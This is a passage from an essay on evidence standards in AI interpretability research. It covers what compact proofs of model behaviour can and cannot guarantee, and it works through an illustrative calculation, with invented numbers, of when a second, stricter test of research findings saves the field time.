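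The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The next proof takes 16 times fewer operations again, but guaranteed accuracy drops by 25 points. The last proof is useless, even though it covers the same accurate models.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they favour explanations that are both accurate and simple. Its experiments give this some support. Among proofs that simplified the attention pattern, the guarantee tended to be better in models where the simplification was closer to the truth. For the kind of proof with the clearest trend, the accuracy of the simplification explained 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

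Even a correct explanation can fail to give a useful guarantee. Suppose ten parts of a model each have an error of up to 1. If the errors are random and independent, they largely cancel, and the total is typically about 3 or less. A proof has to allow for a total of 10 unless it includes a reason why they cancel. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that determine attention, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why small errors don't build up in a network.

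This work took eight researchers and 102 proof strategies, for a task that a child could do. They say the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. According to the January 2026 announcement of *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, the field was not close to fully understanding even these small models. If journals required proofs, they would have almost nothing to publish about language models.

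### An illustration with invented numbers

A calculation with invented figures shows when a second, stricter test is worth the effort. Suppose researchers have 1,000 hunches, of which 10% are true. Their first, loose analysis passes 80% of the true ones (its power) and 30% of the false ones. The strict test passes 80% of true findings and 5% of false ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first test's.

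| Stage | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hunches | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After the loose analysis | 80 | 270 | 23% |
| After the strict test | 64 | 13.5 | 83% |

The strict test removes about 256 false findings and loses 16 true ones. Suppose rediscovering a lost finding takes 10 weeks of work. The table shows how many weeks the field saves by testing all 350 findings, depending on how long a test takes and how much time other people would otherwise waste on each false finding.

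| Length of one strict test | 2 weeks wasted per false finding | 10 weeks wasted | 50 weeks wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 3 | 2,055 | 12,315 |
| 4 weeks | −1,047 | 1,005 | 11,265 |
| 26 weeks | −8,747 | −6,695 | 3,565 |

A test that takes a week is worth running in almost every case in the table. A test that takes half a year is worth running only if others would waste a great deal of time without it. Furman's comparison with capabilities research is relevant because a benchmark provides a second test that takes almost no time. AI agents that can check a project in an hour might bring interpretability closer to having such a test.

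The case for speed looks better if the amount of work is fixed. Suppose exploring a hunch takes one week and a strict test takes four. In 2,400 weeks, a group can explore 1,000 hunches and test the 350 that pass exploration, which leaves 64 true findings and about 14 false ones. If it skips the tests, it can explore 2,400 hunches and end up with 192 true findings and 648 false ones. That is three times as many true findings, but readers can't tell which they are. Skipping the tests is worthwhile only if someone can later separate the true findings from the false ones with little work.

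A field's youth is a poor excuse for weak evidence. A young field probably has fewer good hunches, and if only 1% are true, just 2.6% of its loosely tested findings are true. The strict test raises that to only 30%. If half of the hunches are true, as they might be in a mature field, 73% of the loosely tested findings are true. A young field's untested results therefore deserve less trust, although the field also has more to gain from exploration that leads to better hunches.

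Olah and Jermyn's warning about metrics also holds up. Suppose half of the 270 false findings come from a flaw that the strict test shares, and 80% of that half pass the test. The share of passing findings that are true then drops from 83% to 36%, however precisely anyone measures the results. Olah and Jermyn's signal of structure can do better. If one in five true hunches produces a striking pattern, and only 1% of false ones do, 69% of the striking findings are true without any second test. But if 30% of false hunches produce such patterns, only 7% of the striking findings are true, which is worse than picking hunches at random.

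The calculation treats every finding as either true or false, while most of the corrected claims in the previous section were partly right. It also assumes that people waste the same amount of time on every false finding, but they ignore most papers and build heavily on a few. Suppose the average waste is 10 weeks but all of it comes from one finding in ten. Testing only those 35 findings, at 26 weeks each, saves about 1,640 weeks, whereas testing all 350 loses 6,695 weeks. Even if half of the waste happens before anyone notices that a finding has become popular, the field still saves about 360 weeks.

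The people with the most reason to test a finding strictly are therefore often those who plan to build on it, rather than those who discovered it. On these numbers, someone about to spend a year building on a loosely tested finding has a 77% chance of wasting that year, so a month of testing first would be well worth the time.
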